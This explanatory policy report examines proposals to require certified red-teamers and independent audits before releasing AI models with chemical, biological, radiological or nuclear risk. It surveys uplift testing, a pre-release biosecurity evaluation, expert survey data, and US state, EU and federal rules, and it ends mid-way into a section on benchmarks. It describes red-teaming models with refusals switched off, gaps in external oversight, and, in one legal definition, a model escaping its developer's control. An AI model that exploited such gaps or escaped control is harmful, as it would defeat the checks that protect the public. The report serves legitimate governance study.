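# Certified red-team experts and third-party audits as conditions for releasing AI models with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk

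## What the requirement would be and why it is proposed

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models contain enough knowledge of biology, chemistry and physics that they might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. One proposed pre-deployment requirement would bar developers from releasing a model with CBRN risk until testers of proven competence had attacked it and an independent auditor had checked the safeguards against misuse of its dangerous abilities.

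The requirement concerns the decision whether to release a trained model that the developer's own tests suggest may be of some use to a weapon-maker. The developer has added protections that it believes work, and customers are waiting for the model. For the most part, the developer still decides whether to release it and on what evidence, although CIO Dive reported in September 2026 that California's governor had signed two bills that set up a framework for outside evaluation and audits.

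Campaigners went further in September 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations asked the US Senate for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before deployment (ARI, 2026). They did not say who would count as a competent auditor or tester. The certification half of the proposal is meant to define this.

### The basic terms, with a watch in place of a weapon

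CBRN risk is the risk that a model materially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Materially" excludes the small amount of help that a public library also provides. To illustrate how this risk could be measured, suppose a developer had promised that its public model would not help anyone take apart and rebuild a mechanical watch. Watch repair is a fair comparison because it requires both knowledge found in books and manual skill.

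*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other tools they have. For example, a test could give fifty beginners a broken watch each and internet search, give another fifty the same plus the model, and measure how many more watches the second group repairs. A model that can answer any question about watches can still give no uplift, either because the beginners could have found the answers online or because they lack the manual skill to make the repair.

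A *capability evaluation* tests what a model could do for a misuser if no protections were in place. Testers therefore switch off the model's refusals before testing, because a model that declined every question would score zero regardless of its abilities. Refusals are one kind of *safeguard*, which is any measure that keeps a dangerous ability from misusers. Other safeguards include filters on questions and answers, account monitoring and limits on who gets access. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

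In *red teaming*, people act as determined adversaries, looking for abilities the developer missed or for ways to get help from the model that its safeguards should have blocked. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, complained in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that practitioners apply the term to many distinct techniques, and asked NIST, the US standards agency, to distinguish them.

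A *third-party audit* checks a developer's claims against stated criteria. If the developer claims that its filter stops 99 of every 100 watch questions and that staff review suspicious accounts within a day, an outside body tests those claims by reading logs, interviewing staff and rerunning some of the tests, and then signs a report. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary from two international standards bodies, specifies that the requirements exist before the audit begins. An auditor therefore needs an agreed standard for how good the filter ought to be, whereas a red team can break the filter without one. The same vocabulary defines "third party" strictly. If the developer controls an outside consultant who works on its behalf, the consultant's work still counts as first-party.

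OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra went through much of this process in autumn 2026. OpenAI gave the biosecurity group SecureBio access to the model on 26 October, received the final report on 13 November and released the model on 17 November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version with the biological filters off scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. The score excludes questions the model refused, and it measures what the model knows, not what a member of the public could get out of it.

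More surprisingly, with the filters off, an early version of the new model refused 2.1% of requests in one set of hazardous tasks. Comparable versions of earlier models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have been blocked either way. The model's own trained refusals still mattered as a second line of defence, because someone might get past a filter, and a developer may switch it off for trusted customers.

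SecureBio's work was closer to an evaluation than an audit. The group tested a model and its refusals, and it reviewed its own assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent testing. Under the proposed requirement, someone outside the group would have had to certify the testers.

### Certification, accreditation, registration and licensing

"Certified" is a loose word in this debate, and it can hide who or what has passed which test.

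In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, certification is a third party's formal statement that something or someone meets specified requirements. For a red-team expert, it would state that the individual has shown a defined competence. It would last for a set time, and the issuing body could withdraw it. A training certificate is much weaker. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* explains that bodies that certify people follow their own standard, ISO/IEC 17024, to determine what an individual can do, whereas a training certificate records that someone completed a course and met its learning outcomes.

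Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is fit to test, audit or certify others. The ISO/IEC definition covers impartiality and consistent operation as well as competence, so a laboratory with excellent testers could fail on impartiality because it depends on one developer for its income. An accredited firm could still send a junior team to a hard job, so accrediting the firm does not remove the reason for certifying the people who do the work.

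Registration may not involve any test of an auditor's competence. One of the two new Californian laws, *AB 1405* (CalMatters' copy, 2026), bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit in the state without registering from January 2029, but it requires no examination. The auditor submits a business name and contact details, a list of the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of at most 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. A registered auditor must staff each audit with people who together have the necessary skills, but the auditor initially judges whether they do. The state must also display a notice that registration is neither a recommendation nor an endorsement. The register provides a public list, a channel for complaints and a way to strike an auditor off. These are useful, but they don't show that anyone on the list can test a model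 for biological risk.

Licensing applies to the model, and the developer may not proceed without a regulator's permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) separates a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. The argument for the earlier licence is that a model can be stolen before release, and that developers often use models internally and try them on small groups long before launch. *Certified Safe* (2024) lists prominent support for licensing, including a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley and US Senate testimony from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. A Senate draft of September 2026 comes close to licensing. It would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in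 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The requirement could exist with or without a licence. A law might require only that an auditor sign a report before a developer releases a model with CBRN risk, and allow the release even if the report is unfavourable. Or it might require a favourable report. People who call for "mandatory audits" often do not specify which rule they want.

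### Auditing a model and auditing a company

It is similarly unclear what the auditor would examine and when. A pre-release audit examines one model with one set of safeguards, while a yearly audit examines whether a company follows its own safety policies, how it protects its models from theft, and who can overrule its safety team. A company could therefore pass its yearly audit in March and release a model in May that no auditor has examined.

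*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should focus mainly on the company, because testing a model in isolation misses failures of security and governance, as well as harm from models that a developer uses only internally. It adds that developers keep changing their systems, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra supports this second point. It refused 2% of the hazardous requests under one set of safeguard settings and, less than three weeks later, all of them under a new set, although the underlying model was the same.

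A check before release is still needed. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot take them back, so a yearly audit that finds a problem after release comes too late. Brundage and colleagues themselves want both periodic deep reviews of the things that change slowly and reviews triggered by events such as a new release.

### Why not leave it to the developer?

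The developer has most of the evidence about a model's risks, and in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the companies that build the most capable models as also holding much of the relevant technical expertise. They write that this makes it hard for lawmakers to decide when to act, because acting early may fix bad rules in place and waiting may leave the public exposed. They favour letting companies design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims.

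More openness would help only partly because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many of the details an outsider would need are legitimately confidential. CBRN is one of the clearest cases. Developers already withhold parts of their threat models (their accounts of who might misuse a model and how) because accurate information of this kind could help someone do so. The public therefore cannot check the claims that matter most here, but an auditor bound to secrecy can.

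The developer also gains from release, which can bias its testing even without bad faith. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date, and groupthink, in which people who have worked on a model for a year stop voicing their doubts. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work under commercial pressure. They also note that American drug law made approval before sale mandatory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Few people would want to wait for a similar disaster with a pathogen before requiring outside checks on AI models.

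Even a conscientious developer working alone produces results that are hard for a regulator to use. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, so a regulator cannot easily tell whether a difference between two companies' results reflects the risk of the models or the difficulty of the tests.

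There is some evidence that outside testers find safety problems. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States identified safety issues before release that developers then fixed, and SecureBio's finding is a later example. These cases are good evidence that outside testers catch faults that would otherwise have stayed in the model. But in all of them the developer had invited the testers and was willing to make repairs, so they don't show whether testing would work with a developer who would rather not know about faults.

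However, there may be too few people to do this work. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that qualified auditors are in short supply and that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu supports independent assessors but accepts that they add time and cost. A signed report can also reassure people about things the auditor did not examine, a problem known in financial auditing as the "expectations gap".

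### The 2024 expert survey

Advocates of pre-release audits can point to an August 2024 survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists to judge 27 measures that developers of large models might take. Seventy-six completed the survey, and another 29 started but did not finish. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whether each measure would effectively reduce risk in four areas drawn from the European Union's AI Act: critical sectors such as infrastructure, democratic processes, bias and discrimination, and CBRN together with other serious threats to public health and safety. They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

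Between 62 and 87% of respondents, depending on the risk area, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would work, and almost two-thirds put them in their top ten measures. Agreement was somewhat higher for reporting safety incidents, at 70 to 91%, and was 70 to 86% for risk assessments before deployment. Nearly all respondents (98%) thought the audits were technically feasible, but every measure on the list scored at least 91% for feasibility.

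The sample was small and unbalanced. People from industry made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of respondents (six people). About twelve respondents were CBRN specialists, and everyone rated all four areas, so most of the opinions on CBRN came from people who work on something else. Three of the six authors, including Uuk, were affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation and signed the 2026 letter to the Senate. This affiliation is not a reason to dismiss the results.

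A bigger difficulty is that respondents were told to assume that the law required each measure, that it was carried out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This is a sensible way to compare 27 measures on equal terms, but it assumes away most of what is disputed about audits, including whether enough capable auditors exist and whether anyone would act on their findings. Uuk and colleagues say that agreement is not endorsement, since respondents did not have to weigh costs, and they call for data on incident rates and safety outcomes. The survey can show what informed people expected of a well-run audit in the summer of 2024, and that they ranked it above most of the alternatives, but it cannot show that audits reduce risk.

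The respondents rated an outside assessment that gives "a judgement — or input to a judgement" on a model's safety. Unlike the requirement proposed here, it included no certified testers and no rule that a failing model must stay unreleased. Some of them raised these missing elements anyway. In written comments, experts stressed the auditor's independence and expertise, and at a preparatory workshop that June, one participant thought audits would be powerful only if someone first defined acceptable risk and then stopped the models that failed.

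## Which laws and pledges call for outside testing or audits

Respondents to the 2024 survey had to imagine that the law required each measure they rated. By early December 2026, only one American state, Illinois, had passed a law requiring large AI developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in January 2028. California, New York and Virginia have passed related laws, the European Union has a code of practice, and the White House has issued an executive order and reached a voluntary accord with six companies. Most of these require developers to publish documents or to undergo a yearly check of their procedures. None makes a model's release depend on testing by certified experts, although the European code comes fairly close to making it depend on outside testing.

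### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes it as the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers.

The Act requires any "large frontier developer" to be audited. This means a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with less revenue that trains a model above the same compute threshold must publish a basic report when it releases the model, but it does not need an auditor. The Act does not cover specialised biological models, because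 it applies only to models with broad training data and general-purpose output.

The Act covers CBRN risk as one form of "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A chemical attack that killed 40 people and injured nobody else would not meet the definition unless it also caused that much property damage.

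The Act exempts information already available to the public in much the same form without a foundation model, which follows the reasoning of an uplift test. But uplift can also come from help that no single public source provides, such as collecting scattered facts or finding a beginner's mistake. In the watch example, every step of the repair may be in a manual somewhere, yet the beginner may succeed only because the model worked out which step went wrong. The Act does not settle whether such help counts as publicly accessible information.

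From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer sets its danger thresholds, how it reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. From the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, the developer must hire an independent and competent third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls, but the Act does not require the auditor to test a model.

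How much the audit can reveal about CBRN risk therefore depends on what the developer has promised. Suppose one company commits in its framework to having two outside biosecurity groups red-team every new model before launch, while another commits to seeking external input where appropriate. If the first company skips one of the groups, its auditor should report a deviation. The second company could use no outside testers and still get a clean report. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Auditing developers against their own promises gives them a reason to keep those promises vague.

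The audit under the Illinois Act still has some value. Several developers have made fairly specific public promises about CBRN testing, and until now nobody outside a company has had a legal right to check whether it kept them. The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, but a company that hires its auditor in late 2028 might publish nothing until 2029. No audit duty applies when a model is released in 2026 or 2027.

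Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act. The first time a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the penalty can reach $1 million, and any later violation can cost it as much as $3 million. These maximums equal 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and are trivial for the largest developers. An unfavourable audit does not itself trigger a penalty or stop a release, but it could give the Attorney General evidence that the developer had broken its framework.

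From 1 January 2027, the Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. A developer without one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The clause does not require an audit, but a later amendment could add an audit report to its conditions.

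### California and New York: reports without audits

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both were models for the Illinois law. According to Latham & Watkins, all three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same concept of catastrophic risk, so all three cover CBRN risks.

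*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from another law firm, gives New York's threshold as 100 people rather than 50 and adds that a covered model must have cost more than $100 million in computing power. Those figures appear to come from the bill before New York amended it, so the comparison below follows Latham & Watkins. Neither account lists an audit duty in New York or California.

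Large developers in both states must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties. Latham & Watkins call this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer can therefore meet the requirement with a modest policy on outside testing.

The other main duty is to publish a transparency report when releasing a new model. The Illinois version, which closely follows the other two, requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that involved none can satisfy the last item by saying so. It may also publish the report at the same time as the model, which leaves no time for anyone to read the report and object before release.

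These reports still let customers and journalists see which companies allowed outside testing for biological risk, and the comparison puts some pressure on those that did not. Illinois also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that exaggerated its outside testing would risk a penalty. The Illinois definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to someone mainly for research or evaluation, so a developer can bring in outside testers before launch without triggering the duty to publish.

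The three laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three require a report within 24 hours. Incident reporting is a weak substitute for testing models for CBRN risks, since the first reportable incident could be an attack.

### California and Virginia make rules for auditors

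In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on who counts as a competent auditor, before the state had required any developer of frontier models to hire one.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the enacted text, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also write application requirements and procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, but it has no deadline for designating the first one.

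The law states that developers do not have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate a model in California. It never mentions CBRN, and the criteria it lists concern a system or model "in operation", which suggests that legislators had post-release audits in mind. The main incentive to use the scheme is a clause about lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

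AB 1405, the companion law, requires the agency to set up the register already described by 1 January 2029. According to the official digest in CalMatters' copy, the agency can investigate alleged violations by registered auditors and refer them to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants and accounting firms that meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them. The exemption makes it easier for big accounting firms to enter the market, but it doesn't show that they can judge a biological safeguard.

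Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a state commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation. The group expects a bill in early 2027. The licence would apply to auditors, not models, so even a strict version would let developers release a model without a licence. The group also describes California's two laws as a licensing process, which overstates them because one offers a designation that auditors don't need and the other offers a registration that requires no examination.

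Illinois requires developers to start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, the same day California's criteria for IVOs are due. California's registry is due a year later. Auditors must apply and be assessed by the agency after the criteria exist, so the first Illinois contracts will probably go to firms that no state has examined. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but names no body to confirm it, so the developer hiring the auditor makes the first judgement.

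The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to be qualified. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence that the Act requires. The firm therefore advises developers to start looking now, so some may choose an auditor in 2027.

The first Illinois audits could have a lasting influence on California's criteria. SB 813 directs the Californian agency to consider existing standards and practices, including those of AI auditors, and to align its own criteria with them where practicable. If the first Illinois audits consist mostly of document review, that may become the accepted practice that California then adopts. A better outcome would be for the early audits to reveal what was missing and for the Californian working groups to fix it, which is also possible. The Illinois agency that oversees the Act must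 issue its first report, with any recommended changes to the law, by 1 January 2029.

### The European code: outside testing before release, with exceptions

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with outside evaluators.

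CBRN is one of four risks that every signatory to that chapter must assess, along with loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The signatory must complete a full assessment before it places the model on the EU market, and both its own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. No American law or pledge combines all three features of this duty: it applies before deployment, names CBRN explicitly, and covers the model itself rather than the company's paperwork.

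The Code allows two exceptions. A signatory needs no external evaluators for a given risk if it can show that its model is at least as safe on that risk as a suitable model that has already been assessed. This is sensible for small updates, but it depends on the developer's own comparison. A signatory may also go ahead if it looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because qualified evaluators are in short supply, this second exception could cover many releases.

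To be "adequately qualified", evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk, as well as technical skill and experience in testing models. They also need suitable information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. These criteria reasonably describe a good CBRN tester, but nobody certifies who meets them. The developer chooses the evaluators, and the Commission's AI Office can disagree later. The evaluators report what they found, but the Code doesn't require them to approve the model. The company decides under its own framework whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

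Enforcement is much stronger under the EU AI Act than in Illinois. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Withdrawal does not work once a model's weights are public, so for open models, protection depends mostly on outside testing before release.

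### Executive Order 14409: early access for cyber testing

The United States has early federal testing of AI models before release, but it concerns hacking. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

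The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. Because the 30 days precede that release rather than the public one, the public may wait longer than 30 days after the government first sees a model. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the order set the review period at 90 days.

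The designation does not depend on CBRN risk. A model that was unusually good at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, and the order does not otherwise provide for biological testing. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described a policy focused on cybersecurity and national security, with no formal requirements for developers. A clause in the order bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

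The Center for American Progress, a think tank, disputes that the arrangement is voluntary. It calls the arrangement a licensing system because it sees the administration's use of export controls against the AI company Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers. If that's right, a developer might feel obliged to take part whatever the order says. The clause against licensing would not protect the developer, since it limits only what that section of the order authorises. Informal pressure is a poor way to get CBRN testing because it gives developers no standard to meet and officials can apply it for reasons unrelated to safety.

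Outsiders have also had trouble checking the arrangement. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that Congress could see it while drafting its own rules. The coalition argued that the procedure could be made public without the test questions, though some secrecy is unavoidable when the tests are classified.

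### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The newest American commitment is a voluntary accord that Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt robust internal controls, bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

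Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

The September text had no dates. They were added on 3 December, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that each company has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. There is no deadline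 for finishing the audits.

Oddly, the auditor is in place a month before the standards it is supposed to audit against, and the companies write those standards themselves. An auditor with enough leverage might use that month to push for better standards, but one that helps write them is then poorly placed to judge them.

The auditor's role is not settled. In September, the job was to assess whether the company's controls were working. Under the December statement, which Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Checking controls could mean a few weeks of interviews and document review each year, whereas monitoring model safety would require continuing access and technical staff.

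The reported terms of both documents don't mention CBRN risks. The controls in the September accord are meant to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and to stop models from breaking into technical systems. The December document has similar wording. Duball traces the latest push for safety to a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, which would explain the focus on break-ins. OpenAI faces a class action over the hack. A company and its auditor could read "capabilities" to include biology, but the reported terms don't require them to.

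The accord could still affect the states. Illinois lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't meet that condition. If Congress or an agency made it binding, developers could ask Illinois to accept it, and the state would have to decide whether an audit against a company's internal standards met the condition. The state laws also face a more direct threat from the federal government. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted even though the administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, and Duball mentions earlier attempts in Congress to override state AI rules.

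Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. A signatory can decide for itself that outside testing is not appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

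### What a developer would have to do before a launch in March 2028

To see how these laws and pledges work together, suppose a large American developer plans to launch a model in March 2028. Its own tests suggest that, without safeguards, the model might help a novice with some stages of making a biological weapon.

To launch in Illinois, the company needs a disclosure statement on file, a published framework and a transparency report that goes online no later than the model. It also has to retain an auditor that year, but the auditor may not start until the autumn to check whether the company followed its framework in March. California and New York require a framework and a report. If the company has joined the White House accord, it should have had an external auditor for more than a year, although that auditor may never have looked at biological risk. The National Security Agency may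 have tested the model's hacking skills. Unless the company's framework promises more, the company can launch the model across the United States without any outsider having tried to get dangerous biological help from it.

But if the company also wants to sell the model in the EU and has signed the safety chapter of the Code, it needs independent evaluators with biological expertise before launching there, unless an exception applies. Since companies often launch in many countries at once, the European duty could protect Americans as well. It could also lead a company to launch in the United States first and finish the external tests afterwards.

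None of the existing laws or pledges would require evaluators to be certified or their report to be favourable. The September 2026 Senate draft would, if it passed, make a favourable judgement matter by letting the government block a model it judged unsafe. Anyone who wants the full requirement would therefore have to add to the existing rules. The European Code already covers the timing and subject matter, Illinois requires an auditor and has a clause that makes deployment conditional, and California has the beginnings of a process for deciding who is competent.

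| Instrument | Covers | Outside testing or audit | Main dates | Before release? | CBRN in scope? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; audit only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Yearly audit of compliance with the framework and reporting duties | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Audit: no. Transparency report: before or at release | Yes | Law; up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
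| California SB 53 | Same thresholds as Illinois | No audit; framework describes use of third parties | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency report only | Yes | Law; up to $1 million |
| California SB 813 | AI auditors seeking IVO status | State criteria for IVOs; no duty to use one | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No | Not named | Law, but use of the scheme is optional |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling or conducting covered AI audits | Auditors must register | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | No | Not named | Law; removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
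| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds as Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins | No audit; framework describes use of third parties | 1 January 2027 | Transparency report only | Yes | Law; up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission | Commission recommends how to license auditors | Bill possible in early 2027 | No | Left to later legislation | No duty on developers |
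| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Qualified external evaluators, with two exceptions | Commission's power to fine from 2 August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary code under a binding Act; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | Government tests of cyber capabilities | Framework due 60 days after 2 June 2026 | Yes, up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | No | Voluntary |
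| White House accord | Six companies | External auditor | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit | No | Not named in the reported terms | "Morally binding"; no enforcement mechanism announced |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No deadlines | Left to signatories | No common risk limits | Voluntary declaration |

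## What CBRN testers are asked to find out

Neither the Illinois Act nor the European Code sets a test for CBRN risk that a model must pass. Testers can't measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so someone has to substitute a narrower question that an experiment can answer.

### Turning a worry into a question

A testable question specifies whom the model helps, with which part of the work, compared with which other tools, and how much extra help would be too much. "Could this model help someone make a biological weapon?" is too vague, because any model that can explain viruses helps a little.

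What testers look for depends on who might misuse the model. A novice lacks basic laboratory skills, so testers check whether the model gives clear instructions and helps when an experiment goes wrong. A trained scientist already has those skills and would gain more from new ideas or from specialist knowledge outside their field. A state weapons programme employs specialists, so it would gain little from a model that explains standard methods. Developers' thresholds therefore focus on novices and expert teams.

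Each stage of the work matters because an attacker has to succeed at all of them. Suppose a project has five independent stages and a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The novice would complete the whole project about 3% of the time. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 90% brings the total to just under 6%, while a model that raises every stage to only 60% brings it to almost 8%. A tester who looks only for a large gain at one stage can therefore miss the more dangerous model.

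Testers usually compare a model with internet search, but they could also compare a new model with its predecessor. This takes less work, since the earlier results already exist. But if each model is only slightly more helpful than the last, no single comparison will show a large increase, even when the newest model is far more helpful than the internet alone.

### The developers' thresholds

The largest developers publish thresholds for how much help is too much, and they report test results against them in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. The Anthropic entries below follow the company's wording for Claude Mythos 5.1, and the OpenAI entries come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last row paraphrases the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

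| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background | Meaningfully help them synthesise a known weapon |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team trying to develop a novel weapon | Functionally replace the rare expert talent that such a team lacks |
| OpenAI High | Novices | Give meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats |
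| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full engineering cycle without a human |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Give uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are similar, and both already treat their best models as having crossed them. Assessors have more to do under Google DeepMind's wording, because they must estimate both how much a model would help and how much harm would follow from that help.

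The upper thresholds differ in a way that could change the result of an assessment. A model that makes a competent team of biologists much faster but can't stand in for a world-class specialist might reach OpenAI's Critical level but would fall short of Anthropic's CB-2.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic narrowed its threshold from significantly helping threat actors in general to substituting for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's system card called this a clarification. Mowshowitz calls it a weakening, and he is right, because the new threshold is strictly harder to cross. Whether the narrower threshold makes sense depends on whether a shortage of experts is what holds back novel weapons. If it is, the threshold directs testers to the ability that matters most. If money, time or failed experiments hold people back too, a model could add a good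 deal of risk without crossing it.

None of these thresholds contains a number. "Meaningful" help could increase a novice's chance of success by 20% or tenfold. Someone has to define which test results would meet each threshold before auditors can apply it.

### Question benchmarks

The evidence that is easiest to gather comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Experts write the questions once, and testers can run them on every new model. OpenAI ran four benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra to judge whether it had reached the High threshold, and set an "indicative threshold" for each based on human experts' scores.

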